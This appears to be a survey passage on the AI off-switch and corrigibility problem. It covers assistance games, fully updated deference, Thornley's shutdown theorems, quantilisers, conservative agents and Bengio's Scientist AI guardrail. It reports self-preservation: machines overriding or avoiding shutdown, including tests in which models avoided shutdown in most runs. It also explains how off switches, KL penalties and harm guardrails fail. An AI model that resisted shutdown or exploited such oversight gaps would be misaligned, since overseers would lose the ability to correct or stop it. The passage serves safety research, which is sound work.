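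In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this model treats a mistaken person as someone trying to minimise their own utility, and that its machine never learns what the person prefers. In their version, the machine estimates the person's utility from a set of comparisons the person sends it, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The person may confuse options of similar value. They again find that the machine leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

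### When the machine's doubt misses the error

The theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs about U are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they aren't. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) In its example, a machine can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky act worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct.

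There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine values the risky act at 2 + 52θ. A machine with this error calculates the value as either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky act whatever the person recommends. It is correctly uncertain about θ but has no uncertainty about the sign. The 5% of cases in which the error is present and θ is 1 lower the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

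Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. Under the faulty reward, no value of the reward parameter θ would give a person reason to stop the machine, so it treats an order to stop as a mistake.

Hard-coding obedience helps. The person can recommend the safe act and then order a shutdown. A working machine takes the safe act, for a value of 1, and a faulty one ignores the advice but then stops, for a value of 0. The average is 0.9. This works only if the machine can't avoid the situation in which the switch operates. If it can, the faulty machine avoids that situation and the average is negative again.

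Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward equals what the machine expects to lose by shutting down, the machine is indifferent, and even a trivial gain from avoiding the switch is enough to make it avoid the switch. Carey concludes that designers should want a small, separate shutdown module whose code they can verify and which works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

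Testing the machine's model of people may not reveal faults in it. Under one proposal, the machine obeys for a trial period and then uses its own judgement only if it has predicted the person's choices well. Carey's counterexample is a machine whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The machine passes the test because it correctly predicts each time that the person will choose "the action", but it then always chooses the bad one.

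### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the two sides different information. They find that the best joint plan can have the machine bypass a perfectly rational person, even though both want the same result.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and an assistant knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

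| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This plan is worth 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the plan is worth 7/4. It does better because legacy code is worth running on average, and the person can infer from being asked that the code is modern.

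Always deferring is an optimal plan if the person knows everything the assistant knows, and never deferring is an optimal plan if the assistant knows everything the person knows. Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit, and the plan is worth 1. When the person can see the whole version number, the best plan has the assistant run one kind of code without asking. That plan is worth 4/3, while always asking would be worth only 7/6. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

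Complete communication solves the problem. In the first example, if the assistant told the person which kind of code it has, the person would allow only the two good combinations. Always asking would then be worth 2, more than any plan without messages. Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing one extra message changes the assistant from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

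They note that these results still assume a rational person, a single round and no downside to asking, and they say they don't know how common such cases are in practice. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee the right shutdown behaviour in an assistance-game agent. Two of these are that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

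### Listening without obeying

Neth examines the claim that deferring is a form of learning. In one example, an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so he is 90% sure she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preference. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. The threshold is this low because even when Alice dislikes the hotel, she loses only 5 on average.

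Alice's answer could mislead Rob because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception. At a 2% error rate, a refusal would make Rob 84% sure that she dislikes the hotel. Booking would still be worth 2.8 on average, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, so he would book whatever she said. Hearing her answer does him no harm, which is consistent with Good's theorem, but the theorem covers information that an agent is free to ignore. Deferring means giving up that freedom, so an agent can value learning and still refuse to defer.

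Some agents may not value learning. As the first section explained, an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may turn down free information. Neth adds that Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for its own mistakes. In the running example, suppose the person's answer is perfect but the machine expects to misread it with probability f. The machine then values listening at 8 − 12f, the same as if the person made the mistakes. At 98% confidence, a 4% chance of misreading the answer is enough to make the machine act without listening.

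*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person can serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their instructions. Neth accepts that it can be rational for a machine to overrule people who are probably mistaken, but only if the machine's prior is reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because the machine would let itself be corrected, so designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. If the machine's deference depends on its prior, they have to specify the prior correctly instead, which may be just as hard.

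Designers could try to make the machine assume that people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts that this would work, because many useful tasks require an accurate model of people, and a machine that trusted every signal would do badly at them.

### The problem of fully updated deference

In the original off-switch game, the machine can learn about its objective only from the person's response to its proposal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, because a machine with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) develop this point into a general objection, which Astral Codex Ten sets out. It runs as follows:

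1. A machine has several hypotheses about what people want, and it expects their behaviour to show which is right.
2. People try to switch it off, which is evidence that its current plan is wrong.
3. The machine could shut down and leave the matter to people. It could also stay on, study them until there is nothing more worth learning, and then pursue the objective it has arrived at.
4. If it is much more capable than people, the second option has a higher expected value under every hypothesis it holds.
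5. It can foresee this before it has learned anything, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

Suppose the machine starts with three equally likely hypotheses. Acting on the right one is worth 1, and acting on a wrong one is worth 0. People's attempt to stop the machine rules out the first hypothesis, so guessing between the other two is worth 0.5. The machine expects people to achieve 0.7 if it shuts down. If guessing and shutting down were its only options, it would shut down. But if it can study people to learn which hypothesis is right, and doing so reduces the value by 0.05, staying on is worth 0.95.

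Making people's behaviour less informative doesn't avoid this. The machine expects people to achieve 0.7 only because it expects them to act differently under different hypotheses, so watching them will reveal which one is true. If they would act the same way under every hypothesis, the machine could copy them or do better. If observation can't remove all doubt, the machine maximises the average over the remaining hypotheses, as in the proof in the first section, and behaves as if its objective were fixed.

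None of this harms people if the machine ends up with the right objective. To illustrate the danger, Astral Codex Ten describes a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. When people object to blue, it asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips. The machine correctly resolves its uncertainty about the colour but never questions whether people want paperclips at all.

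### Replies, and what the dispute turns on

In an exchange with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, also printed in Astral Codex Ten, Russell replies that continuing to observe is an act the machine can propose. Unless the machine is certain that this is harmless, it has a reason, by the off-switch theorem, to let people refuse. He also thinks the paperclip example works only because the machine's prior assigns zero probability to what people really want. He adds that if the final objective were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the possible value, they would still probably be far better off than by their own efforts.

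Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule we can currently state to produce values so far from human ones that maximising them would destroy everything people care about. Even a machine with a perfect rule wouldn't let people switch it off, though they would never need to.

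Defenders of value uncertainty also reply that if the machine's hypotheses include the truth and it reasons well, its belief that shutdown would be worse for people is probably correct, and people should want it to continue. If the belief is false, either the prior left out the truth or the machine is better at acting than at forming accurate beliefs. On this view, fully updated deference combines two familiar problems. In principle, a designer could avoid leaving out the truth by giving some probability to every objective that a computer program can express, but nobody can carry out that calculation. The second problem can arise if training favours systems that act effectively over systems that judge accurately.

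The reply is right about where the fault lies, but the off switch is still unreliable. As Carey argues, people need a switch most when something else in the machine has gone wrong, and the prior is one of the things that can go wrong. Even if the machine is uncertain about the reward, someone still has to specify a learning procedure that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers had hoped that a machine willing to accept correction would spare them from specifying how to learn human values. The previous section explained why behaviour alone can't supply such a procedure. If someone found one, it might be safer to run it and inspect what it had learned before building an agent to act on the result.

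The disagreement depends on whether a refusal would convince the machine. Here the proposed act is "stay on, learn, then act", which is again assumed to be worth 10 if the learning ends well and −20 if it doesn't. A machine that is 80% sure of its learning procedure defers to people who err up to a third of the time, while one that is 99.9% sure defers only to people who err less than 0.2% of the time. If all of a machine's hypotheses imply that its learning will end well, it can only treat a refusal as a mistake. Astral Codex Ten likewise concludes that the dispute depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that people can't correct.

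A machine has more reason to defer while it still has much to learn, and can learn it only with people's cooperation, than after it has learned nearly everything it can. Value uncertainty could therefore be useful for a while even if the objection is right about the end point. How long it stays useful would depend on how quickly the machine learns and how well researchers come to understand human judgement.

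### Shutdown without value uncertainty

Other researchers try to make a machine accept shutdown whatever its objective is. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, defines the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. Under certain conditions, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to get the outcome it prefers. An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

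In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that an agent may prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop because it takes the request as a warning of harm. He compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. His argument uses the same reasoning as the off-switch game, so it depends on the same conditions.

Thorstad also reviews tests of real models. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Google DeepMind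 researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Clear instructions evidently matter a great deal, but these were 2025 models with little at stake, so the tests are weak evidence of what a more capable system would do if it had much to lose by stopping.

One line of work based on Thornley's ideas trains agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a more successful short run to a less successful one, and likewise for long runs, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. As with incommensurable goods, adding a small bonus for staying on doesn't create a preference. The same bonus would push an indifferent agent towards avoiding shutdown, which is the weakness Carey found in exact compensation.

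Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents like this to collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to choose between short and long games almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad objects that choosing at random wastes value. If a short game offers one coin and a long game ten, an ordinary agent gets ten and one that chooses at random averages 5.5, and the gap grows as the long game offers more coins. The loss follows from the design, because an agent that always chose the longer game to get more coins would have a reason to resist shutdown.

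Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts deference into the objective itself. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Waiting scores 1 and acting without permission scores −1, so acting loses 2α₁, where α₁ is the weight on deference. Nayebi sets the weights so that

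2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

where α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on truth, reversibility and the task, and B is the largest possible size of the task score. The right-hand side is the most that acting could gain on the other scores, so in a single round the agent always waits.

This holds regardless of how confident the agent is, how often the person errs and what each side knows. In the running example, where the agent is 98% confident and the person errs 10% of the time, Nayebi's agent loses 0.6 in task value by waiting. In the file-deletion game, always waiting would reduce the result from 7/4 to 1 if the assistant couldn't communicate. Nayebi's version lets the assistant send messages, so it could truthfully report the kind of code and reach 2.

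Waiting for permission doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the standard for accepting correction and still do harm on average. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume, among other things, that the person switches the agent off whenever its act looks worse than stopping, so the guarantee doesn't cover a person who approves everything.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also aims to make an agent accept correction whatever its goal. Its method modifies the goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The paper notes that the off-switch result, by contrast, requires an agent already trying to maximise a person's utility.

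These designs must still work after training. Nayebi shows that if the five scores are learned, the chance of a failure in a single round is at most a constant times (ε₁ + 4ε₂), where ε₁ measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy and ε₂ is the largest error in the learned objective over every possible history. It is hard to ensure that ε₂ is small, because learned rewards tend to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, and a low average error on test data would not rule out a large error in the one situation where the agent has most to gain by ignoring the switch.

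## Caution about possibilities the model leaves out

Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses a model can represent and leaves none for anything else. If the truth is not among them, a problem called misspecification, more data can increase the model's confidence in a false hypothesis. The previous section described how a wrong prior can make an off switch ineffective in this way, and the same problem can arise with simple factual questions.

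### How more data can make a forecast worse

Suppose a system that prescribes a drug considers only two possible rates for a side effect, 10% and 40%, and starts by giving them equal probability. The true rate is 20%, and exactly 20% of the patients in its data have the side effect.

| Patients seen | Probability that the rate is 10% | Probability that the rate is 40% | Forecast for the next patient |
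|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 62% | 38% | 22% |
| 100 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 10.3% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | about 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 10.0% |

Each patient with the side effect multiplies the odds in favour of a 10% rate over a 40% rate by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and each patient without it multiplies them by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Ten patients, two of whom have the side effect, therefore multiply the odds by 0.25² × 1.5⁸, or about 1.6. The system's forecast was closer to the truth before it had data from any patients than after it had data from 1,000.

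*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for independent observations. When the model leaves out the truth, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from it. Here the divergence is 0.044 for the 10% hypothesis and 0.092 for the 40% one, so the posterior concentrates on 10%. The closest hypothesis can still lead to the wrong decision. A doctor who would prescribe the drug only if the rate were below 15% would wrongly prescribe it.

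If the system had given the true rate even a one-in-a-million prior probability, about 300 patients would typically have been enough to make it the most probable hypothesis. A person could also catch the error by comparing the forecasts with the results. If the rate were 10%, about 100 of 1,000 patients should have the side effect, give or take 9, but 200 have it. The posterior doesn't show this mismatch because it compares the hypotheses only with each other.

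Checking a system's estimates against outcomes comes too late if the first bad outcome is a catastrophe. It also can't expose a hypothesis that fits everything seen so far and fails only in a new situation. Several proposals therefore limit what a system may do, instead of relying on its estimates being right.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser starts from a distribution over actions that people already trust, such as the actions a competent person would take. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The motivating example is a machine told to make money on the stock market, which would not take into account whether it accidentally caused a crash.

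A q-quantiliser ranks actions by estimated utility, keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability under the trusted distribution γ, and picks among those at random in proportion to γ. At q = 1 it imitates γ, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

The quantiliser's probability for an action, Q(a), is γ(a)/q if the action is in the top fraction and zero otherwise (an action on the boundary falls in between). So Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative,

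E_Q[c] = Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ γ(a)c(a) = E_γ[c]/q

With q = 0.01, if the trusted distribution causes some harm once in a million decisions, the quantiliser causes it at most once in ten thousand. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions lead to it. Likewise, if people would very rarely hand the task to a dangerous maximiser, a quantiliser would do so at most 1/q times as often.

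The earlier three-answer example, in which the rare answer C had the highest proxy score and the lowest true quality, shows how to choose q.

| q | How often the quantiliser gives C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

A quantiliser helps when good actions are fairly common and bad ones are much rarer than q. If nearly every action with a high estimated utility is harmful, no value of q gives a good result. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before.

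### Where the quantiliser's guarantee fails

The bound is relative to γ, so it gives little protection if γ is already risky. If people cause the harm in 1% of cases, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could cause it every time. The bound also applies to each decision separately. At the limit in the earlier example, a system that made 10,000 decisions a day would cause one such harm a day on average, while the people it imitates would cause one every hundred days if they made as many decisions.

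The risk is greater for plans with several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and people take each of them 1% of the time, independently. People would then cause the disaster once in a million attempts, but a system that quantilises each step separately at q = 0.01 could cause it every time. Quantilising whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over them.

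The calculation also treats the harm from an action as fixed. One trader occasionally selling a share does no damage, but thousands of copies of a system selling at once might cause a crash. In practice, engineers would learn γ from examples, so the guarantee would be relative to a model of people. That model may assign some probability to things people would never do.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

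*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the trusted distribution with a mentor whom the agent can ask to act in its place. The agent has a list of world models that each predict observations and rewards from the entire history so far. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

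Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. A familiar plan is worth 0.5 under all of them, while a new plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 respectively. At β = 0.95, the agent needs only the first two models, which total 96%, and it chooses the new plan because that plan's worst value is 0.8. At β = 0.97, the agent has to include the third model, so the new plan's worst value drops to 0 and the agent chooses the familiar one. Pessimistic rewards in RLHF apply similar caution to the score of a single answer, whereas this agent applies it to everything that might follow from an action.

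Such an agent would explore very little on its own. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

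(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model μ. The proof uses a second model, a twin of μ, that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The term c_E is the twin's prior probability divided by w(μ). Until E happens, no data can distinguish the two models, so the twin stays plausible as long as μ does. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks.

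This works for disasters that nobody has thought to describe. It also applies to welcome events that have never happened, so the mentor has to cause those first too. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. In one of the paper's examples, choosing heads earns a reward of 1, choosing tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

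The required caution can be extreme. If w(μ) and c_E are both 0.001, β must be 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that w(μ) rises before the agent takes over. If it had risen to 0.9, a β of roughly 0.99999 would be enough.

All these results assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, that the models can include the twin, and that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Including every computable world model makes the first assumption mild, but computing the posterior then becomes intractable. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a capable agent, and their performance results don't bound how long the agent takes to reach the stated performance.

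A shorter list of models makes the calculation feasible but makes misspecification possible again. In the drug example, an agent with β = 0.95 would plan for both rates after ten patients. After 100, it would plan only for the false rate of 10%, so it would lose its caution just as its error became serious.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

As explained earlier, the KL penalty in RLHF can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, find another weakness in the reference model, which largely imitates people. A Bayesian imitator should be unsure what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to acts the person would never perform. Reinforcement learning can then select for those acts.

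A policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitator, and the person being imitated can too, while the policy's divergence from the person is large. Suppose a person never does X, while the imitator gives X a probability of 1%. The divergence of the person from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does X.

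Cohen and colleagues' main theorem uses an ideal imitator that assigns a prior probability to every computable model of the person, halving it for each extra bit in the model's program. Any such model has a variant that switches, after some unprecedented event E, to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the instruction to switch adds Δ bits to the program, the variant keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's probability, because no data from before E can count against it. A policy that behaves this way therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits. If Δ were 30, the limit would be about 21 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) over the agent's whole lifetime, or 0.00002 nats per action over a million actions.

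The construction resembles the twin in Cohen and Hutter's proof, except that the possibility the data can't exclude gives the agent room to exploit instead of making it hold back. More training data hardly helps, because the agent can wait for another simple event that has never happened. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

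To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student. The open model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and served as the reference model. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and they capped the total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats of divergence from the reference model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, after which silence was the likely continuation. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the reference model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89%.

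A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy probably differed more from real people than from the model of them. Silent replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same cap on total divergence, so the average divergence per token is a poor guide to safety. For comparison, a quantiliser that applied q = 0.01 to whole conversations would have a divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

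The experiment supports only part of the theory. The policy did exploit a simple behaviour that the imitator hadn't ruled out, namely silence. But the theorem's argument is about behaviour that is simple because it earns a high reward, and silence is simple for a different reason. The theorem also describes an imitator that no one can build.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The pessimistic imitator gives them 60%, 30% and 0%, and asks for help with the remaining 10% probability. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person does. So a policy within a given KL budget of the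 imitator is also within that budget of the person.

The probability that the imitator asks for help falls to zero over time, but nobody has found a tractable way to approximate this imitator for a large model. An ensemble might be a start, although Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities.

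### Bounding the probability of harm

A system could also screen each proposed action by estimating its chance of doing harm. Averaging the estimate over hypotheses can hide a serious warning. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is both plausible and alarming, by maximising

P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

They use the probability of harm under that theory as the bound.

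| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average chance of harm is 2.8%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action. The cautious rule uses theory B, which gives a bound of 20%, so the guardrail would block the action. But if theory C were true, 20% would be far too low.

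Bengio and colleagues prove that, if observations are independent and a countable set of theories includes the true one, the bound is correct once there is enough data, but they don't establish how much is enough. They also derive bounds for data that aren't independent. In general, a tighter bound holds with less certainty. An agent might also learn to reach states in which harm occurs but the records don't show it.

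### The Scientist AI proposal

A guardrail of this kind needs a predictor that has no goal its answers could advance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building one, called Scientist AI, to assist research and check the actions of other AI agents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design and a safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

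The design first rewrites the training data. Most text becomes a record that somebody said something, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as observed facts. The Predictor then learns to estimate the probability that a claim is true, treating the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why people made it. This should let it learn about human goals and lies without adopting them.

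Training uses a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after the Predictor gives an answer may affect its score. Separate code, called the Scaffold, controls which answers are released. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. If withholding carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and releasing a risk of 3 in 10,000, the increase is about ln 3, or 1.1.

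Small increases can add up. A hundred answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.05 would turn a risk of 1 in 10,000 into about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of a whole sequence of answers as a further condition that developers must check or assume.

Forecasts can also affect what they predict. If the Predictor rates a bank run as unlikely, customers may stay calm, and if it rates one as likely, they may rush to withdraw their money, so either forecast could prove accurate. The Scaffold has to choose between them by written, audited criteria. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which proposes oracles that return a set of answers, also places the problem in the Scaffold rather than the Predictor.

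### Could a predictor acquire goals?

One worry is that a system trained to predict well would learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that influencing the world can't improve the Predictor's score on a fixed dataset. Developers must also avoid choosing between versions of the Predictor by how their answers turn out, because that would indirectly reward influence.

Training might still happen to produce a network with goals of its own. The paper's main theorem addresses this by grouping possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss:

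P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The theorem is a short calculation if we assume a limit on C, so the argument depends on whether R and C are both small, and nobody can compute either directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that claim.

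Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single flaw, such as underestimating the harm done by flattery, could cause all the errors, and if 1% of Predictors had that flaw, R could be as high as 1%.

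A network might also encode beliefs that never appear in its answers. To address this, the design calls for explanations made of plain statements, and the Predictor itself must evaluate the probability of each one. Bengio and colleagues consider this only a partial solution.

Exact Bayesian inference is intractable here too. Bengio and colleagues answer that approximation errors call for wider safety margins and more abstention but don't give the Predictor an incentive to steer the world. Their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. The argument also assumes that the hypotheses include a correct model of the world, which they defend by allowing any model expressible in language, mathematics or code. Even then, they leave open whether the posterior would reflect the relevant dangers. An honest predictor limited to the two hypotheses in the drug example would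 report a risk of 10%.

### What exists in late 2026

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and it was still building the system in November 2026. The safety paper states what the rewriting of training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it and leaves testing to future work.

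The work listed on LawZero's *Research* page that month included theory and experiments on existing language models, but no trained Predictor. In one experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activations on one sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it doesn't show whether the Scientist AI design works.

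A more direct test would be to fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective and the rewritten data, which Bengio and colleagues suggest as a source of evidence. The fine-tuned model would still differ from their design, in which the Predictor doesn't start from a pretrained language model.
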